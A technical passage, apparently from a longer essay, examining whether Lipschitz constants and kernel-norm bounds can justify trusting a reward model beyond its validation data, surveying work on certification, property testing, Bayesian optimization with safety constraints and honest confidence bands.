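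Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether the constant is below a given number. This is a worst-case result, so good upper bounds may still be possible for particular networks.

To see how loose the bounds are, they trained small networks with 20 units per layer on a problem with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search finds nearly the true constant. They compared this value with the product bound and with the estimate from their own method, SeqLip, which accounts for how well the stretching directions of neighboring layers line up.

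| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant hardly changes between four and seven layers, while the product bound grows ninefold. At ten layers the product bound is more than a thousand times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound is 36 million and SeqLip lowers it to about 5 million. A grid search over images is infeasible, so it is unclear how far either bound is above the true constant.

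### Attention on unbounded and bounded inputs

Transformers pose a further difficulty because the input to a self-attention layer determines both the vectors the layer averages and their weights. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A self-attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, after some linear maps. The layer computes the weights by taking dot products between the vectors, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

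Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be any size. A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the sequence be x, s and −s, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The output at the first position is then

(e^(x·x)·x + e^(x·s)·s − e^(−x·s)·s) / (e^(x·x) + e^(x·s) + e^(−x·s))

At x = 0 all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If x rises slightly, weight shifts from −s to s. A larger s makes this shift faster and increases its effect on the output. The slope at x = 0 is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

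However, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that transformers normalize the vectors that enter attention, so their length cannot exceed some radius R that depends only on the network's parameters. For n tokens within that radius, they prove that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, which grows at most roughly in proportion to R²√n.

They also measured the slope of attention layers at real inputs, taken from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. In most of the models, the slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the input length in tokens, and inputs designed to be difficult raised the rate to √n. In a trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it could grow even faster than √n, apparently because the vectors were larger in longer inputs. This matters for reward models because optimization can make answers much longer. At a rate of √n, going from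 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the constant by 10, so a developer's bound for short answers would not cover long ones.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that train on their own curated outputs, uses boundedness to justify assuming that rewards are Lipschitz. It argues that real data are finite and that standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. This is correct but establishes very little, because any function on a finite set of distinct inputs has a finite constant, even one that jumps by a million between neighboring texts.

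Changing the architecture is another option. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between vectors and make two of the weight matrices equal. The resulting layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, though their bound on it grows with sequence length.

### Training a transformer to stay smooth

A developer could also keep the reward model's Lipschitz constant small throughout training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They capped the spectral norms of the weight matrices after every training step, removed the normalization layers and rescaled attention.

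They also changed how each layer combines its output with its input. A transformer normally adds the two. Even if the layer's constant is 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such additions can bring the bound to 2¹², or 4,096. They instead took a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the input and 1/N on the output, where N is the number of layers. If the layer's constant is 1, the average's constant is at most 1.

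On small problems this worked well. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Two classifiers of small photographs both had about 45% accuracy, though their bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound withstood larger adversarial changes to the images.

Next they trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. The unconstrained baseline predicted 39.4% of next tokens correctly, and a model with a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21.2%. To match the baseline, they had to let the spectral norms rise to 16 and train on four times as much text, and the upper bound on the constant rose to 10²⁶⁴.

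If a reward model's scores span 20 points, a bound of that size limits the difference in score only between inputs less than 2 × 10⁻²⁶³ apart. 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so the bound rules out nothing. It also isn't evidence that the model is erratic, because the calculation assumes that every layer receives the largest vectors the earlier layers could produce and stretches them as far as its weights allow, and these worst cases multiply. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case, which seems right. But small internal values on ordinary text don't establish how steep the model's steepest slope is, since that slope could be at an input nobody has tried.

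The model with a constant below 10 has a proper guarantee, but that kind of guarantee would be less useful for a reward model than it sounds. The researchers measure the distance between two texts by the largest difference between their vectors at any one position, and they cap the size of each word's vector at 1. Two texts of equal length are therefore at most 2 apart, and changing one word can move a text as far as changing every word. The score of a reward model with a constant of 10 could therefore change by 20 points when a single word changes.

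### What researchers could certify in late 2026

The main use of Lipschitz bounds in deep learning is certification, which means proving that no change below a given size can alter a model's decision. If a reward model scores an answer 3 points above a fixed alternative, no change to the answer smaller than 3/Lp can reverse that preference. This limit is 3 when Lp = 1 and less than 0.0002 when Lp = 19,248.

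*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. Researchers can build convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and certify each prediction with a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable distances, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

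A certificate can also be wrong. A common way to compute a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and reports too large a safe distance. When Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier of this kind, they found exploitable flaws in an existing implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set, even though adversarial examples existed within the supposedly safe distance.

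One can look for the worst output over a limited set of inputs instead of a single constant for the whole network. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for one attention head, which computes a single set of attention weights. The problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens if both can vary within boxes and one of them is the query, the token whose output the head is computing. Once the attention scores can vary by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

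However, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, or if each token comes from a short list of substitutes, such as synonyms. With 20 tokens and 10 candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but the method needs only about 2,000 attention scores. This would suit reward models if they had a single layer, but in later layers each vector depends on many words, so the candidates at different positions no longer vary independently.

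For the hard case, Ataei developed an approximate certificate and tested it on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, letting every token vector move by a fixed fraction of its length. When the vectors could move by 0.1%, the certificate always came within 10% of the output's range of movement. At 1%, it did so in 37% of cases, and at 2%, in 24%. Replacing a word with a different one would usually move its vector by much more than 2%. Each certificate also covers only one head, while a reward model's score depends on all of its heads and layers together.

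### Testing smoothness by querying the model

A property tester decides whether a function has a property or is far from having it by querying the function at chosen inputs, so it doesn't need the network's weights. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, give such a test for functions on a grid, where each input is a list of n whole numbers from 1 to k. A function is c-Lipschitz on the grid if changing one coordinate by 1 never changes the value by more than c.

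A function's distance from being c-Lipschitz is the smallest share of its values that would have to change to make it c-Lipschitz. The test always accepts a c-Lipschitz function. If the distance is more than ε, the test rejects with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it raises that probability. If the distance is between 0 and ε, the test may accept or reject. The number of queries is proportional to n·log(k)/ε.

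To apply this to a reward model, the tester starts with an answer and 100 optional edits, which give 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) versions. The tester picks a version at random, switches one random edit on or off, and checks whether the score changes by more than c. A function that is far from Lipschitz must exceed this limit on a substantial share of such pairs, so with ε = 0.01, on the order of 10,000 pairs are enough. A failure is conclusive because the two versions' scores differ by more than c.

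A pass is much weaker, because it is evidence only that changing at most 1% of the scores would make the function Lipschitz, and 1% of 2¹⁰⁰ is still about 10²⁸ versions. Suppose the reward model is smooth except that it overrates one version by 70 points. Its distance to the property is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it will almost certainly pass the test, which counts all inputs equally. But an optimizer favors the inputs with the highest scores. If the starting policy produces all the versions equally often, an overrating of about 69β, where β is the temperature in the tilt formula, is enough for that version to make up half of the optimized policy's outputs.

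One way around this is to repair the function. Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, design filters that answer each query to a function by looking up some of its other values and returning a corrected one. With high probability, the corrected values form a Lipschitz function over the whole grid, and if the original was already Lipschitz, the filter leaves it unchanged. An optimizer that saw only corrected scores could not exploit an isolated spike of 70 points.

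The obstacle is the number of lookups. Suppose there are d optional edits and scores range from 0 to r, in units of the change permitted per edit. Any such filter provably needs about (d/r)^r lookups in the worst case, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Ignoring that factor, 100 edits and a range of 20 would require 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, lookups for one score.

### What a certified reward model would still lack

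Even if someone overcame all of this and certified a reward model with Lp = 1, the bound on the gap would still depend on the target's unknown constant, Lt. As Brau and colleagues note, certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an input can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighborhood around that input.

A low constant is also easy to obtain without improving anything. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has Lp = 0, and training against it leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides Lp by 1,000, but if the developer also divides β by 1,000, the optimized policy stays the same.

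A cap on Lp can even guarantee an error if the scores keep their meaning as predictions of human preference. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against a given number of edits. A similar certificate for a reward model might guarantee that changing one word never moves the score by more than 2 points. If the answers "It is edible" and "It is poisonous" are really 10 points apart, that reward model must get the difference wrong by at least 8. A reward model that matched the target exactly would have Lp equal to Lt, so a developer who does not know Lt cannot tell whether a cap on Lp is too tight.

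## Kernel-norm assumptions and the guarantees of Bayesian optimization

A Lipschitz constant depends only on a function's steepest slope, so a target with one steep stretch gets the same bound as a target that is equally steep everywhere. A bound on the RKHS norm, which measures a function's complexity relative to a chosen kernel, can describe smoothness in more detail. It is also the standard assumption in Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that search for the best input of an unknown function using few, noisy measurements. The proofs that these methods succeed require a numerical bound on the target's norm, which nobody knows how to obtain for human judgement of text, and fresh measurements of the target throughout the search.

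### What the norm measures

A kernel k(x, y) gives the assumed similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With ℓ = 0.5, points 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.98, and points 2 apart have a similarity of 0.0003.

Each kernel comes with a space of functions, its RKHS. The basic members are weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), and the norm of such a sum is

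‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·aⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Rapid changes increase the norm. With ℓ = 0.5, a function that equals 1 at two points 0.1 apart can have a norm of about 1, but a function that equals 1 at one of those points and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 10.

Suppose the norm of f is at most B and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. Then, for all x and y,

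|f(x)| ≤ B and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B·√(2 − 2k(x, y))

The bound on differences is a Lipschitz bound with constant B, in a distance defined by the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, it implies an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, but a function can have a finite Lipschitz constant without having a finite norm. In the toy case, where the proxy is p(x) = x, target B turns downward at x = 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no finite norm under this kernel. Target A, the straight line, has no finite norm either, because the kernel's space contains no polynomial except zero. A developer can avoid the problem with target A by applying the assumption to the gap between proxy and target, which is zero everywhere under A.

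### Extrapolating from one observation

Gaussian-process regression turns a kernel and some observations into an estimate with error bars. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel supplies the covariances, and the mean before any observation is usually zero. After n observations, the mean and variance at x become

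μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here y lists the observed values, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the observed inputs, K holds the similarities among those inputs, and λ² is the assumed noise variance. The observed values appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ. The error bars therefore depend on the kernel and on where the tester looked, and they stay the same however irregular the observed values are.

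If the observations contain no noise and the target's norm is at most B, then t(x) lies within B·σ(x) of μ(x) at every x, even if the target is not random.

Suppose a tester makes one noise-free observation, t(1) = 1, and wants to know t(3). With the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 0.5, the similarity between 1 and 3 is e⁻⁸, or 0.0003. The estimate is therefore 0.0003, and σ(3) is 0.9999999. So t(3) is somewhere between about −B and B, which already followed from the norm bound before anyone observed anything. Other kernels give other answers from the same observation:

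| Kernel | Estimate of t(3) | Band around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.0003 | ± 1.00·B |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 5 | 0.92 | ± 0.38·B |
| Periodic, with period 2 | 1 | ± 0 |
| Linear, k(x, y) = xy | 3 | ± 0 |

The linear kernel's space contains only straight lines through zero, so the value at one nonzero point determines the whole function, and the proxy is exactly right at 3. Under the periodic kernel, the function has the same value at 1 and 3, so the proxy is 2 too high at 3.

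Even with unlimited data from [0, 1], conclusions about the gap at 3 would depend on the choice of kernel. Every function with a finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel is analytic, so its values on any interval determine it everywhere. If the gap is zero on [0, 1] and has a finite norm, it must also be zero at 3, whatever B is. Matérn kernels are a common alternative whose functions need only a limited number of derivatives. Under a Matérn kernel, a suitably rounded version of target B has a finite norm, so the gap at 3 can be large. The developer cannot determine from comparisons on [0, 1] which of these kernels is right for the gap.

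### The upper-confidence-bound algorithm

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyzed a simple search rule called GP-UCB. One of their examples is finding the hottest spot in a building with battery-powered temperature sensors, when each reading drains a battery. In every round the algorithm

1. computes μ and σ from the readings so far;
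2. picks the input x with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βₙ·σ(x);
3. measures the real function at x and adds the result to the data.

The width βₙ, which has nothing to do with the temperature β in the tilt formula, determines how many standard deviations the band extends on each side. Srinivas and colleagues gave the first version, and *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) narrowed it considerably. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, state it as

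βₙ = B + (R/λ)·√(2 log(1/δ) + γₙ)

B is the assumed bound on the target's norm, R measures the size of the noise, and δ is the probability of failure the user will accept. The maximum information gain γₙ is the largest value of log det(I + K/λ²) over all sets of n inputs, and measures how much n observations could reveal about the function. If the target's norm is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the target stays within βₙ·σ(x) of μ(x) at every input and after every round.

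Let x* be the best input and x the one that the algorithm picks. If the band is valid, then

t(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + βₙσ(x*) ≤ μ(x) + βₙσ(x) ≤ t(x) + 2βₙσ(x)

The outer inequalities hold because the band contains the target at x* and at x. The middle one holds because x has the highest upper bound. The algorithm therefore loses at most 2βₙσ(x) in that round. It can lose a lot only where σ is large, and the measurement it then takes there reduces σ. The information gain limits how long this can go on, because the sum of σ² over N rounds grows at most in proportion to γ_N. The total loss over N rounds, called the cumulative regret, is then at most of order

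β_N·√(N·γ_N)

The assumed norm B enters the regret bound through β_N, which adds a term B·√(N·γ_N). The algorithm also uses B to choose where to measure. If the true norm is larger than B, the upper bound at the best input x* may be too low, and the algorithm may never try x*.

For the squared-exponential kernel in a fixed number of dimensions, γ_N grows only like a power of log N, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Hu, He and Sutherland (2025), in *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions*, give the general regret of such algorithms as about γ_N·√N, which is √γ_N times the known lower bound. Methods that eliminate poor candidates in stages reach that bound, but they often perform poorly in practice and can require a lot of computation.

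Hu and Simchi-Levi proved in November 2026 that nobody can narrow the width in general. For a kernel they constructed, some ways of choosing the inputs produce an error of order B + (R/λ)·√γₙ, in units of σ, more than half the time. They choose each input in response to earlier noise. For a fixed validation set, the width grows only logarithmically with n under suitable conditions on the kernel. The norm term remains in either case. No one has yet determined whether the squared-exponential or Matérn kernels on their own require the full width.

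### Optimizing after the measurements stop

The regret bound relies on a valid band and on continued queries of the real target. The band alone limits the loss in a single round to 2βₙσ(x), but the total loss stays low only because each query reduces σ at the input just tried. If GP-UCB stopped measuring, μ and σ would stop changing, and it would choose the same input in every round. If that input were far from the data, it could lose about 2B each time.

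A frozen reward model has at most the valid band, and only if someone has assumed a suitable kernel and norm bound and computed the band from the validation data. The developer could then choose the answer with the highest lower bound, μ(x) − βₙσ(x), and be fairly sure of getting at least that value. Far from every validated answer, the lower bound is about −B or lower, so this rule would normally select answers close to validated ones. Developers usually maximize the score p(x) instead, without computing σ.

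Collecting new human comparisons between rounds of training restores some of the queries, but it does not reproduce GP-UCB, because the policy generates answers with high scores, whereas GP-UCB also looks for answers with high uncertainty. Srinivas and colleagues warn that a search that follows only the estimate tends to get stuck in shallow local optima.

A method that still queries the true function can guarantee a form of safety without assuming a bound on the kernel norm. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use feedback on the safety of each trial to adjust how cautious the next choice is. They prove that the share of unsafe trials stays below a limit that the user sets, whatever the safety function looks like. The limit has to be above zero, because the method learns from unsafe trials. The method would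 not help a developer who never finds out which outputs were bad.

### What happens when the norm is wrong

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses the same kind of band to search for a good input without ever trying an unsafe one, meaning one whose true value is below a threshold h. For a robot, the inputs might be controller settings, and an unsafe setting might cause a crash. The user supplies at least one input known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L. If the lower confidence bound at a safe input exceeds h by some margin, every input within margin/L of it must also be safe, and SafeOpt adds those inputs to its safe set. It then considers the safe inputs that could be the maximum or could help enlarge the set, and measures the one where the band is widest.

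Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven width with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the effect on 100 random functions defined on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14.

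They first tested the band. For each function, they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations between 0 and 1, fitted them with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations over the whole interval. On average, it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, so some functions must have left the band almost every time and others almost never. A likely reason is that the datasets contained no observations outside [0, 1]. Far outside that range, σ is nearly 1 and the band is about ±2, but a norm of 10 allows values up to 10. Using a constant width of 2 therefore means assuming that the function stays between −2 and 2 far from the data.

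Next they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run. For the function with the most violations, 2,862 runs had at least one unsafe measurement when they used the rule of thumb. No runs did when they used the proven width with the true norm of 10 and a permitted failure probability of 1%. When they understated the norm as 2.5, 1,338 runs did, compared with the roughly 100 that a 1% failure rate would allow.

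The table shows results for all 100 functions. Final performance is the position of the best input found on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant width 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
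| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average violation rate was below the promised 1%. That average does not show that the guarantee held, because the guarantee applies to each function separately. A user has only one function, which could be the worst one.

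Overstating the norm is safe but can keep the algorithm from exploring. At twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs never started, because the band was so wide that the algorithm could not show any new input to be safe. Even the true norm stopped 30% of the runs. So a user can't just enter a huge number, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it isn't clear what would count as a very conservative norm.

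### Why practical knowledge does not yield a norm bound

Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well and can write it in many equivalent ways. Fiedler and colleagues review these formulas and conclude that, except in trivial cases, none of them can currently be used to get a numerical upper bound on the norm from realistic knowledge about a function.

Some of the formulas build up the norm from the function's values at finitely many inputs. They work for any kernel, but in numerical use they give only lower bounds. If a target is 1 at one point and −1 at a point 0.1 away, its norm is at least 10 in the earlier example, but it could be a million because of the target's behavior elsewhere. The formulas also need exact values, and a user has noisy ones. Heuristics can estimate the norm from data, but their estimates do not restore the guarantee.

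Other formulas express the norm as a kind of energy. For many kernels, such a formula splits the function into waves of different frequencies and gives the high frequencies the most weight, so a jagged function has a larger norm than a smooth one. However, an engineer who knows that a robot's performance changes gradually with its settings can't calculate from that whether the norm is 5 or 500.

In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) distinguish assuming that the norm is finite from assuming a known bound on it. They consider the finiteness assumption harmless in most cases and the known bound a severe limitation. Much of kernel-based learning does not need a known bound, because its error rates require only that the target belongs to the space, and its algorithms do not use the value of the norm. The 2024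 paper is more cautious even about finiteness. A target can have a finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel with one length scale but not under the same kernel with another.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

The same researchers propose an algorithm called LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, which keeps the norm out of the safety decision. SafeOpt already needed a Lipschitz constant L. LoSBO also needs a bound E on the size of the noise in any measurement. After measuring a value y at x, it adds every input x′ for which

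y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, so by the Lipschitz bound, the true value at distance d from x is at least y − E − Ld. If the safety threshold is 0, the measured value y is 3, E is 0.5 and L is 10, then every input within 0.25 of x is safe. This is certain if L and E are correct.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe input to measure next. A wrong kernel or width can make this search inefficient but can't make it unsafe, so users can tune both freely. In the experiments, LoSBO used the same rule-of-thumb width of 2 that had caused many violations in SafeOpt, but it had no violations and the best final performance. It doesn't have SafeOpt's proof that the search will explore enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores too little in some unusual cases, though they never came across one.

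Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by evaluating each test function on a fine grid and adding 10% to the steepest slope, which no one can do with an unknown function. The experiments show that LoSBO is safe and efficient when L is right, but they don't show that users can find L. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers often can, because a limit on slope has a plain meaning in engineering and can come from physics or detailed simulations. For a reward model, the developer would still need a suitable distance between texts and a value for L.

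### Learning from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons and not from measured values. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, study this case. In each round, the learner proposes two options and a person picks one, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Kayal and colleagues assume a known kernel and a known bound B on the norm of the target. They then define a kernel on pairs of options:

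k((x, x′), (y, y′)) = k(x, y) + k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y)

Under this kernel, the difference t(x) − t(x′) has the same norm as t does under the original kernel, so the same B applies to comparisons.

If nearly everyone prefers one of two options, another vote reveals little about how much better it is. The analysis measures this difficulty with a factor κ, the reciprocal of the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve where it is flattest. For an even match, the reciprocal is 4. If values range from −5 to 5, two options can differ by 10, and κ is more than 22,000. An earlier regret bound was proportional to κ², which in this example is about 485 million.

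The new algorithm avoids this by working in stages. Given 10,000 comparisons, it uses 100 in the first stage, 1,000 in the second and 3,163 in the third. Within a stage, it always compares the pair with the greatest uncertainty. Because this choice doesn't depend on the answers received during the stage, the narrower band for fixed data applies. At the end of the stage, it discards every option that some other option beats with high confidence. Later stages therefore compare only options of similar value, where each answer is informative.

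For a large enough number of comparisons T, the regret is at most of order √(Γ(T)·T), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is the information gain for pairs. This is the same order as the best bounds for direct numerical measurements. B is still a term in the band's width, as in GP-UCB. According to *Open Problem* (Mussi, Drago and Metelli, 2024), a similar band also applies when a person gives a single option a thumbs up or down, though the estimated chance of approval can then fall below 0 or above 1.

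Kayal and colleagues also bound the error of the option that the algorithm recommends once the comparisons are over. The algorithm reaches this bound by asking about uncertain pairs until little uncertainty remains about any option that could be the best. This removes the need to extrapolate, so the bound is not a guarantee for a frozen model. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions d. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) comparisons. With d = 32 and ν = 2.5, halving the error takes about 28,500 times as many comparisons. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that performance can suffer greatly when the dimension is high and the smoothness low.

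### A kernel and a norm for judgements of text

Kayal and colleagues ran one test that involved text. They used an OpenAI model to turn the Yelp reviews of each of 275 restaurants into a list of 32 numbers, and applied a squared-exponential kernel to these lists. Their algorithm asked for comparisons between restaurants to find ones that a user would rate highly. Over 60 runs, it had lower average regret than the earlier method they compared it with. This shows that a kernel on text representations can guide a search, but it is not evidence for any particular norm bound. The search was also limited to a fixed list of 275 options, whereas a language model can write answers unlike any that people have judged.

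A developer who wanted a guarantee for a reward model would need a norm bound large enough to allow similar answers to have very different values, but a larger bound also widens the error band far from the data. Suppose people value the answer "It is edible" about a poisonous mushroom at −5 and the answer "It is poisonous" at 5. If the kernel gives the two answers a similarity of 0.98, the target's norm must be at least 50. The band far from the data is then at least ±50 wide, although the values of all possible answers might span only 20 points. If the developer instead assumes a norm of 10 and a person has judged only the correct answer, the band for "It is edible" runs from about 2.9 to 6.9, which excludes the true value of −5.

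A shorter length scale would lower the similarity between the two answers and allow a smaller norm. If their similarity fell to 0.14, a norm of 7.6 would be enough. But a shorter length scale would also lower the similarity of every other pair, so more answers would count as far from the data and get a band of about ±B.

The norm also grows with the number of separate things that people care about, because the squared heights of bumps too far apart to overlap add up. If people's judgements depended on 10,000 unrelated facts, each worth 5 points up or down, the norm would be about 5 × √10,000, or 500. A band narrower than ±10 at a new answer would then require σ below 0.02. With one noise-free judgement nearby, the new answer would have to be within a fiftieth of a length scale of the judged one, so the band would be valid but allow almost no extrapolation.

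Kayal and colleagues call membership in a common kernel's function space a very general assumption, because functions in that space can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region. But a function that matches human judgement to within 0.01 points might still have a norm in the billions, and a band based on that number would be useless. As with Lipschitz constants, every function on a finite set of texts has a finite norm under kernels like the squared-exponential.

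One alternative is the neural tangent kernel, which is derived from neural networks. It treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights affect its outputs on both in similar ways. For extremely wide networks with suitable initial weights, training by gradient descent closely resembles regression with this kernel. Kayal and colleagues note that its information gain can grow faster than √T, in which case the earlier regret bounds for comparisons are vacuous. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the network's architecture and how its weights are initialized, not on anything about people. Assuming that human judgement has a small norm under this kernel therefore means assuming that such networks can learn it easily. That may be true, but it is close to a quantified version of the general belief that deep learning tends to find the right function.

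A developer could instead compute the kernel from the trained reward model, using its gradients or last-layer features. This kernel would reflect what the model has learned about text, but like a distance based on hidden states, it could miss the same differences as the model. If it gave the two mushroom answers, which the reward model cannot distinguish, a similarity close to 1, one human judgement of either would make σ almost zero and the band very narrow for both.

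## Whether smoothness can be estimated from data

A developer who cannot state a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound in advance cannot get one from the validation data alone. Samples can show that a function is at least a certain amount rough, but justifying trust in a proxy beyond the data requires an upper limit on roughness. Several methods provide an upper limit, but each does so by adding an assumption.

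### Spikes between the samples

Suppose a tester measures a function without noise at 100 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and every reading is zero. The function may be zero everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, or it may have a triangular spike of height 1 between two neighboring points. The points are 1/99 apart, so a symmetric spike that fills the gap rises from 0 to 1 in half that distance, with a slope of 198. Narrower spikes are steeper and shorter ones are shallower, so the readings are compatible with any Lipschitz constant.

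The samples do give a lower bound on the maximum slope. If two readings 0.01 apart differ by 0.5, the slope must reach at least 50 somewhere between them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that the lower bound on the RKHS norm is the smallest norm of any function that passes through the samples, which a computer can calculate. If all 100 readings are zero, this bound is zero.

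If the tester already knows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 10, a hidden spike can be at most 0.05 high. Without that knowledge, the tester can only sample more densely. Ruling out spikes of height 1 with slopes up to 200 takes about 100 samples on a line, 10,000 on a square grid and 10²⁰ in ten dimensions. Gentler spikes of the same height take fewer samples to rule out, but the number is still very large in high dimensions. Kayal and colleagues used 32 dimensions to describe restaurants, and ruling out spikes with slopes up to 10 in that many dimensions takes at least 5³², or about 2 × 10²², samples.

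### Why honest confidence bands cannot adapt

One might object that such spikes are contrived, and that with enough data any spike still hidden will be too small to matter. Statisticians have studied how small a spike must be to stay hidden, using confidence bands that, like GP-UCB's, should contain the whole function with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, calls a band honest if its reliability is never much below the stated level once the sample exceeds some size that is the same for every function under consideration. Without honesty, users cannot know whether their own sample is large enough. A band adapts if it shrinks as fast as would be possible if the user knew the function's smoothness. With n observations, the best attainable width for smoothness s is proportional to (log n / n)^(s/(2s+1)). Lipschitz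 functions have s = 1, and functions whose slope is Lipschitz have s = 2.

Low proved in 1997 that no band can be both honest and adaptive over full classes of this kind. Two functions show why. One is zero everywhere on [0, 1], and the other is zero except for a triangular bump 0.01 high, with sides of slope 1. Aguilar and colleagues give a bound on tests which implies that, even with a million evenly spaced measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, no test can identify the right function more than 66% of the time in both cases.

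If a band contains the true function with 95% probability, whichever of the two functions that is, it can serve as a test that chooses the bumped function whenever the band contains it. A band less than 0.01 wide at the peak cannot contain both functions. If the band were nearly always that narrow when the true function is zero, this test would be right more often than any test can be. So even when the function is zero everywhere, the band must be at least 0.01 wide at least 29% of the time. A user who knew that the function was constant would need a band only 0.004 wide. With a trillion measurements, these widths become 0.0001 and 0.000004, so more data increases their ratio from 2.5 to 25.

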